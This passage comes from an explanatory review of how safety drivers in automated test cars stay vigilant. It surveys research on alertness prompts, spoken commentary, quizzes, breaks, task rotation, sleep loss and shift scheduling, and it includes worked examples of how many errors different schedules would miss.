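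A wrong or late answer can lead to a second prompt, and a second miss can trigger an intervention. The intervention may be an audible alert, a live video feed or a call from support staff, who can suggest a break. If the answers suggest serious fatigue, the car may have to pull over. The system can vary the timing so that experienced specialists don't learn when to expect prompts, and it can prompt those who have recently missed some more often.

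The reasoning is that people perform best with a moderate level of stimulation. Favaro and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research found the alertness benefit "short lived", so the prompts have to continue for as long as the drive is monotonous.

A missed prompt is hard to interpret because specialists must be free to ignore prompts when safety requires it. The driver may be dozing or may be watching a child near the kerb, and in the second case a follow-up prompt could be a distraction. The software could withhold prompts in traffic it recognises as difficult, but it can't do so for a hazard it hasn't detected.

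Drivers can also answer correctly without paying attention to the road. If each question has two possible answers, a driver who presses at random will get two in a row wrong only 25% of the time. With four possible answers, this rises to 56% (0.75²). The questions also need to be about something that changes, because a driver can correctly report rain several minutes after they last paid attention to the road.

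Prompts would also miss short lapses. If the first prompt comes after five minutes without activity and the driver has ten seconds to answer each one, a driver who falls asleep right after pressing a button could sleep for more than five minutes before anyone intervenes. At 30 mph, the car would travel over 2.5 miles in that time. The prompts might still keep some drivers from falling asleep.

### Speaking a commentary while watching for hazards

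Police forces and advanced driving courses teach commentary driving, and some experiments suggest that it helps people recognise hazards later. In a 2010 simulator experiment by Crundall and colleagues, learner drivers trained in commentary crashed less and braked sooner than an untrained group. But these drivers were tested after their training had ended, while a safety driver would have to speak and watch for the car's errors at the same time.

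In two experiments, Young, Chapman and Crundall (2014), in *Producing a commentary slows concurrent hazard perception responses*, found that people who spoke a commentary while watching for hazards responded more slowly than people who watched in silence. The second experiment also included a shorter, clipped style of commentary. Both styles made people slower and less accurate than silence, and the clipped style was no better than the full one.

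The speakers moved their eyes more often, but they first looked at the hazards no later than the silent group did. The delay therefore seems to have come between looking at the hazard and responding to it, so a camera that tracked only their gaze would not have detected the delay.

Young, Crundall and Chapman (2017), in *Commentary driver training*, separated the effect of hearing an expert's commentary from the effect of giving one's own. They randomly divided 48 licensed drivers, with an average age of 20, into four groups. Everyone watched a 30-minute driving video and pressed a key for each hazard, but only half heard an expert's commentary. They then took three hazard tests of about seven minutes each. Half of those who had heard the expert, and half of those who had not, gave their own commentary during the first two tests. Everyone was silent during the third.

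| | Silent in the first two tests | Speaking in the first two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Heard the expert | Found more hazards in the first test only, and no faster | Found fewer hazards and took about 0.4 seconds longer to respond |
| Did not hear the expert | Comparison group | No significant harm to speed or accuracy |

The drivers who improvised a commentary were no slower, so talking by itself didn't cause the delay. Young and colleagues suspect that drivers who had heard the expert made more predictions about what other road users would do, but they didn't analyse recordings of the speech to check. If they are right, employers face a difficult choice, because safety drivers need to think ahead, but thinking ahead may be the part of commentary that slows them down.

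The delay was just as clear in the second test as in the first, but by then the speakers had practised for only about seven minutes. A safety driver who gave commentaries every day might learn to do it without responding more slowly. The analysis of response times also included only nine people from the group that heard the expert and then spoke.

Young and colleagues point out that drivers on a real road might compensate by slowing down. A safety driver can't do this without taking over, because the software sets the speed. At 50 km/h, a car travels 5.6 metres in 0.4 seconds.

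In the third test, when everyone was silent, the groups did equally well, so neither hearing the expert nor practising commentary had a lasting benefit over looking for hazards and pressing a key. In most earlier studies, the comparison group had watched the video without a task, so some of the apparent benefit of commentary may have come from actively searching for hazards.

Having test drivers silently mark hazards with a button may not be enough to keep them vigilant. Participants in Greenlee's first simulator experiment did this and still missed more hazards as the drive went on.

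### A quiz against monotony

Tasks whose only purpose is stimulation can keep people from getting sleepy. In *It's Out of Our Hands Now!* (2017), Jarosch, Kuhnt and colleagues had 56 BMW employees take two rides in a simulated Level 3 car. On one ride, they watched a tablet in the centre console, which showed a new letter every 10 to 15 seconds, and touched the screen whenever the letter was a lower-case "p". On the other, they answered multiple-choice quiz questions on the same tablet. After 25 minutes, the car prompted them to take over because of an accident ahead or a sensor failure in a bend.

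During the letter task, participants rated themselves as increasingly sleepy, and their eyes were closed for a growing share of the time. Their sleepiness ratings didn't change significantly during the quiz, but the quiz didn't make them significantly faster at taking over.

| Reason for the takeover | Average time after the letter task | Average time after the quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Accident ahead | 2.65 s | 3.14 s |
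| Sensor failure in a bend | 2.47 s | 2.31 s |

One person crashed after each task. Each average in the table comes from about half of the participants, and individual times in the accident scenario varied by more than a second and a half either way, so a real difference of half a second could easily have gone undetected. Jarosch and colleagues also think longer rides might have revealed an effect.

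The experiment provides even less evidence about noticing errors. Participants looked at a tablet during both tasks, as a Level 3 car allows, until they received a request to take over. A safety driver absorbed in the same quiz could stay wide awake but miss the stopped van, and sleepiness ratings would not reveal the problem.

Conversation leaves the eyes free but can still take attention away from driving. Phone calls are known to distract drivers, but Young and colleagues note that talking to a passenger doesn't always make driving worse. A passenger can see when traffic is getting difficult and stop talking. A remote colleague who phoned to keep a safety driver company would need at least a view of the road to do the same.

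### Road messages read aloud

Spoken information about the road might stimulate drivers while being relevant to their driving. *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention* (Pi-Ruano, Fort and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 39 people in a motorway simulator. Electronic signs showed five messages about roadworks and lanes, and the drivers had to take full control only for the one that called for a lane change. Each person drove once with the signs alone and once with a voice that also read the messages aloud.

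With the voice, they responded correctly an average of 158 metres before the sign, compared with 67 metres without it. At the 110 km/h speed limit, that is about three seconds earlier. They also distinguished the critical message from the others slightly better. Much of the gain in distance follows from the design, because the voice began 250 metres before the sign, when the text was still too small to read. The result is a good reason to give drivers information early, but it doesn't show that the voice made them more vigilant.

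In a second task, more relevant to vigilance, the drivers followed another car and had to brake if its brake lights stayed on, but not if they flashed for half a second. The voice had no significant effect on how quickly or accurately they responded.

Pi-Ruano and colleagues nevertheless argue that the messages raised alertness. Drivers who had the voice on their first drive took an average of 1.8 seconds to brake across both drives, compared with about 2.15 seconds for those who had it on the second. Their brain activity also showed none of the signs of falling alertness seen in the other group on its second drive. The researchers think the voice had a lasting effect in the first group, but in the second group only offset fatigue that had already built up.

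A simpler explanation is that the first group happened to contain quicker drivers. The two groups differed in their general tendency to mind-wander before the experiment began. The participants' job also differed from a safety driver's, because the car controlled only its speed and the participants steered throughout.

A test car could announce what it has detected and what it plans to do, such as "stopped van, slowing". The driver could then notice a failure when the car approached a van without announcing it. But silence is easy to overlook, and after many correct announcements, drivers might start listening to the car rather than watching the road.

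### Pointing and calling

Japanese train drivers point at a signal and say aloud what it shows. Under this practice, the driver near Didcot who cancelled two warnings without checking the signal would have had to look at it to name it correctly.

Calling signals can still become a habit, and a driver who has passed 99 green signals might call the hundredth one clear before reading it. Pointing makes this less likely only if the driver looks at the signal before speaking. A railway can at least compare recordings of the calls with what the signals showed to find drivers who call signals without reading them.

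Safety drivers could use a similar method at places where they always need to look. Calling "left clear, right clear, behind clear" there would target the kind of missed glance seen among the Linköping bus operators. But pointing would be a poor idea because the driver may need that hand for the wheel.

Call-outs are harder to define and check away from such places, because a test car can make an unexpected mistake anywhere, while a signal has a known position and only a few possible meanings. A company could compare a driver's call-outs with the car's log of detected objects, but the log would not include objects the car missed, which are the most important ones to call out.

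### When the added task gets in the way

In the stopped-van example, the driver has 1.9 seconds to notice the failure and brake. If giving a commentary adds 0.4 seconds to the response, a driver who normally needs 1.2 seconds will still brake in time, but one who normally needs 1.6 seconds will not.

Commentary could still be worthwhile if it prevented enough lapses. Suppose, as an invented example, that a silent driver's attention lapses 10% of the time and the driver misses every error during a lapse. Commentary reduces the lapses to 4% but delays every response by 0.4 seconds. If more than about 6% of errors leave so little time that the delay alone causes a miss, commentary does more harm than good. In this example, commentary would suit a quiet road where the driver can see far ahead better than a crowded street.

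Occasional prompts interfere much less with monitoring. A prompt that occupies the driver for five seconds every five minutes takes up only one sixtieth of the drive, so few errors would occur during it. But the driver has nothing extra to do the rest of the time, and nobody has established how long the benefit of each prompt lasts for safety drivers.

Responding on a tablet like the one in Uber's test cars takes the driver's eyes off the road. Drivers should be able to complete any added task by voice or with a button they can find by touch, and to abandon it without penalty.

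### A trial with working safety drivers

A company could settle much of this by testing added tasks with staged errors. It would randomly assign each driver's shifts to normal supervision, button prompts after a period of inactivity, or short spoken call-outs at junctions and crossings. Late in each shift, the car would make one staged error without an alarm. Some of these errors should occur while the driver is answering a prompt or making a call-out, when the task is most likely to interfere with supervision.

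The company would need to record hits, false alarms and the time from the start of each error to the driver's first control action. The quiz experiment shows that sleepiness ratings would be useful but couldn't replace these measures. If drivers under normal supervision catch 75% of late-shift errors, the company would need at least about 250 staged errors in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 85%. Fifty drivers could provide these in 15 shifts each.

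The company should then repeat the trial after two months of daily use. If call-outs help at first but not later, drivers have probably learned to make them without thinking, and it should change or drop the task.

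## Breaks, task rotation and shift scheduling

An employer can shorten stints instead of giving drivers more to do during them. Drivers need rest from two kinds of fatigue, which Favaro and colleagues call task-related and internal. Task-related fatigue can reduce detection within tens of minutes, even in someone who slept well. Internal fatigue comes mostly from poor sleep, and is the sleepiness that builds up over a long shift or a week of short nights. A driver can have either one alone, and their effects add up when they occur together. A short break may relieve task-related fatigue but can't replace a lost night's sleep.

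### Half an hour on, half an hour off

Mackworth's observers did best in the first half-hour, even when the watch lasted only an hour, according to *Vigilance and Sustained Attention*, a set of online research notes. When he alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests, the rests restored their performance. This schedule is simple but expensive, because employers would pay each monitor to rest for half the shift.

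How rest is divided also matters. The air traffic controllers mentioned earlier did better with 20-minute periods of work and rest than with hour-long ones, although both schedules gave them the same total rest.

Breaks can be much shorter when the task is short and intense. In *Rest is best*, Helton and Russell (2015) had 521 students watch small ovals flash up every 1.2 seconds and press a key when one appeared 25 millimetres from the centre of the screen instead of 20. Their sensitivity fell within three and a half minutes. Some students then rested for 1.76 minutes while others did another task or carried on, before all of them returned to the ovals. The table gives sensitivity as A′, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

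| Activity during the interruption | A′ before | A′ after | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.860 | 0.913 | 12 ms faster |
| Remembering letters | 0.859 | 0.882 | 4 ms slower |
| Watching for a rare letter | 0.867 | 0.871 | 25 ms slower |
| Remembering the positions of dots | 0.863 | 0.853 | 18 ms slower |
| Carrying on with the ovals | 0.874 | 0.831 | 41 ms slower |

After less than two minutes of rest, students performed roughly as well as they had at the start. During the rest, they received a message every 20 seconds saying how much time remained. Helton and Russell think these messages matter because a break of unknown length can become another vigil, spent waiting for the task to resume. A safety driver waiting in a parked car for the next assignment may be in that position.

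### Rest or a change of task

Whether switching tasks works as well as resting depends partly on why attention fades. If monotony is the cause, any change should help. If monitoring uses up a mental resource, a new task should help only to the extent that it doesn't use the same resource.

Helton and Russell predicted from resource theory that rest would help most, remembering letters would come second and carrying on would be worst, with the other two tasks in between in either order. The results matched this prediction for both sensitivity and response time. Only 2 of the 120 possible orders fit it, so the chance of a match by luck was 1.7%. But if we assume only that rest would come first and carrying on last, that chance rises to one in three. The experiment's best evidence for resource theory is that a rest with only a countdown to look at helped more than three tasks that were more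 stimulating. Even that isn't decisive, because the students may have relieved their boredom by daydreaming.

Other experiments suggest that changing tasks can help maintain performance. In *Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering* (Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki, 2025), 45 students pressed a key for every digit except 3. Halfway through, some watched a three-minute film of landscapes, some did a different mental task and some carried on. Accuracy fell significantly only among those who carried on. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Ralph and colleagues in which both resting and switching to a demanding task reduced the decline in performance.

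The two kinds of break seemed to work differently. Chen and colleagues used a mathematical model of decisions in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough to respond. After the film, students gathered the evidence for holding back as quickly as before. After the change of task, they gathered it more slowly but waited for more of it before deciding. Waiting for more evidence is reasonable for avoiding mistaken key presses, but it could be dangerous for a safety driver with less than two seconds to react. However, the students' response times didn't change significantly.

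Neither kind of break reduced mind wandering, which increased in all three groups. The breaks improved accuracy only when students said they were on task. Each group had only 13 to 17 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, but it gives employers no reason to assume that drivers will stop daydreaming after a break.

The benefit of breaks may also shrink with repetition. Ross, Russell and Helton (2014), in *Effects of breaks and goal switches on the vigilance decrement*, had people judge the lengths of lines. Participants' sensitivity fell steadily during the task. The first rest break reversed the decline, but the second did not. Switching goals during the task didn't help.

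These experiments don't establish how soon attention fades again after a break. Helton and Russell measured performance for less than two minutes after the break, and Chen and colleagues for about 11. Mackworth's results suggest that half an hour of rest restores good monitoring for roughly another half-hour, but a two-minute break may restore it for much less time.

### Rotation at airport checkpoints

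The Right Attitudes blog post *Mix it Up; or, How to Beat Vigilance Decrement* (2020) describes how US airport screeners rotate between X-ray screens, bag searches, document checks and pat-downs, and sometimes rest for 30 minutes every two or three hours. The post presents rotation as a remedy for the vigilance decrement but cites no trial at a checkpoint.

The two airport studies described earlier give some support to the usual limit of about 20 minutes at the X-ray screen, but in both, screeners' hit rate fell over time only when they inspected many bags a minute. A limit based on workload might therefore suit screeners better than a fixed time limit. Neither study shows whether moving to another station is as good as resting.

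A two-person test crew can rotate by swapping seats, as the Oxfordshire bus drivers did every hour or two. But if the person in the passenger seat watches the road and logs events, the new task overlaps heavily with the old one, so by Helton and Russell's reasoning the swap would restore little attention. Reviewing video of other test drives would have the same drawback. Cleaning the car or taking a walk would probably restore more.

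### Short sleep and automated driving

Automation seems to tire drivers sooner, especially those who are short of sleep. In the simulator experiment mentioned earlier, Vogelpohl and colleagues tested 60 drivers, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Trained observers rated each driver's fatigue for one minute in every five, looking for signs such as slow blinks and nodding.

| | Automated driving | Manual driving |
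|---|---|---|
| Five hours' sleep or less | Half of the drivers moderately fatigued after 20 minutes | Same level after 45 to 50 minutes |
| Eight hours' sleep on average | Medium to high fatigue within 35 minutes | Almost no signs of fatigue in an hour |

A full night's sleep delayed fatigue in the automated car but didn't prevent it. Rested people stayed more alert when they drove manually, which supports mixing manual driving into a test shift. When simulated rain forced drivers to take over, the sleep-deprived group took longer to do so than drivers who were only bored.

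The sleep-deprived group drove in the evening, so the time of day may have added to their fatigue. The participants also weren't professional safety drivers watching for mistakes. But a professional who has slept for five hours needs sleep as much as anyone else, and short nights were common among the Linköping bus operators too.

Hospital staff provide some evidence about professionals. In the University of Washington doctoral dissertation *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments*, Prendez (2026) tested 23 health workers, mostly junior doctors, in sessions with and without recent sleep loss. Those who had slept better the night before reacted faster in a standard vigilance test. Sleep quality over the past month also predicted reaction time in an earlier analysis of fewer participants, but the final model did not include it, so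 it is unclear how long the effects of a week of poor sleep last.

One reason a break can't replace sleep may be that connections between brain cells grow stronger while a person is awake, and deep sleep brings them back into balance. Chong and Baldwin, who describe this hypothesis, suggest that the build-up could also explain the fatigue caused by demanding tasks. The build-up can't fully explain the vigilance decrement, since Helton and Russell's students recovered in two minutes without sleeping. Favaro and colleagues point to research on "local sleep", in which parts of the brain enter a sleep-like state while the person remains awake. If this affects regions that control movement, a driver could look awake and still respond badly.

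### Waymo's scheduling advice

In Waymo's 2022 framework, Favaro and colleagues recommend stable routines. If start times have to change, they advise employers to move them later rather than earlier, and to do so gradually, for example by two hours a day for two days. They cite evidence that people sleep better when shifts start progressively later rather than progressively earlier.

Moving shifts only to later start times can take a long time. Changing from a 6 a.m. start to a 2 p.m. start takes four two-hour steps, but returning to 6 a.m. by moving later each day takes eight. The framework therefore allows a direct change to an earlier start after extended time off.

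It also recommends flexible breaks on top of normal ones. Drivers can take a break when they feel tired, or the company can offer one to a driver who hasn't noticed the signs of tiredness. Waymo also found that specialists in two-person crews tended to time their extra breaks to suit their colleague rather than themselves, which is another reason not to leave the decision entirely to them.

Flexible breaks work better for sleepiness than for the vigilance decrement. Sleepiness varies from day to day and often has visible signs. A driver whose detection has worsened after 30 minutes may feel and look fine, so nothing would prompt a break. A fixed limit on each stint is therefore safer for the vigilance decrement.

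The framework suggests that drivers who are too tired to continue be moved to off-road work that isn't critical to safety. This removes part of the penalty for admitting fatigue, but it works only if the company has someone else to take the shift. A company that schedules only as many drivers as it has cars will be tempted to send the tired driver out again.

### Which remedies are practical?

Prendez also reviewed 52 studies of ways to improve vigilance and sorted them into 18 types of intervention. The dissertation rates how easily people could keep up each type without outside support, taking into account how long the intervention lasts, how often people have to repeat it, and whether it needs special equipment or another person's help.

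| Rating | Interventions |
|---|---|
| High | Breaks, caffeine, sugar-based drinks, chewing gum, meditation |
| Middle | Sleep, changes to the task, exercise, training, monetary rewards, peer pressure, sensory stimulation, drugs, light colour, brightness |
| Low | Electrical brain stimulation, light applied to the head, feedback from brain or body signals |

Meditation probably belongs in the middle group, because study participants typically repeated it more than seven times and a high rating, as the dissertation defines it, requires fewer repetitions.

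The review ranks remedies by how practical they are, not by how well they work. Chewing gum, for example, ranks above sleep because it takes less time. Only two of the 52 studies tested breaks. The review also left out studies that found no significant effect on vigilance, so it can't show how often breaks fail. The search put sleep at a further disadvantage by excluding papers that mentioned sleep, fatigue or drowsiness in the searched text, although four sleep studies still got through.

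Breaks are the obvious first measure for a test fleet because they need no equipment and the employer controls the schedule. Caffeine is just as easy to provide, but if taken late in a shift it may reduce the driver's sleep that night. Improving sleep takes more planning. Employers can't control whether drivers sleep, but they can leave enough hours between shifts and avoid sudden early starts.

### An eight-hour shift in 30-minute and 60-minute blocks

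The way a company divides a shift can matter even when it doesn't change the total amount of monitoring. The table compares four schedules under these assumptions:

- The shift consists only of monitoring and breaks, with no inspections or paperwork.
- A break follows every block and restores the driver fully.
- The car makes one error per half-hour of monitoring.
- The driver catches 90% of errors in the first half-hour of a block and 80% after that.

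| Schedule | Blocks | Monitoring | Time beyond the first half-hour of a block | Errors missed per shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes on, 30 off | 8 | 4 hours | 0 minutes | 0.8 |
| 60 minutes on, 60 off | 4 | 4 hours | 120 minutes | 1.2 |
| 30 minutes on, 10 off | 12 | 6 hours | 0 minutes | 1.2 |
| 60 minutes on, 20 off | 6 | 6 hours | 180 minutes | 1.8 |

The last two schedules both include six hours of monitoring and two hours of rest. But the driver with hour-long blocks, like the stints that many drivers in China reported, spends three of the six monitoring hours past the first half-hour of a block and misses 50% more errors than the driver on the other schedule. With two three-hour blocks, each followed by an hour's break, five of the six hours would be past the first half-hour.

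The assumption of full recovery is the most doubtful, especially for ten-minute breaks late in the day. If those breaks restored nothing, the driver on the 30-and-10 schedule would catch 80% of errors in every block after the first and do worse than the driver with longer blocks and longer breaks. To do better, the driver needs the ten-minute break to bring detection back to about 84.5%, a little under half of the loss. The second break failed in Ross and colleagues' study, so a company should test the schedule before adopting it.

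Much of the decline in vigilance on laboratory tasks comes in the first 15 minutes, and Google's early testers behaved incautiously less often in very short sessions than in long ones. Blocks of 15 minutes might therefore be better than half-hour blocks. But each new block requires the car to stop or a second driver to take over, and whoever starts monitoring needs time to work out what the traffic and the software are doing.

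None of these schedules would protect a driver who arrives after five hours' sleep, because that driver may be fatigued before the shortest block in the table ends. Such a driver needs off-road work for the day and an early night.
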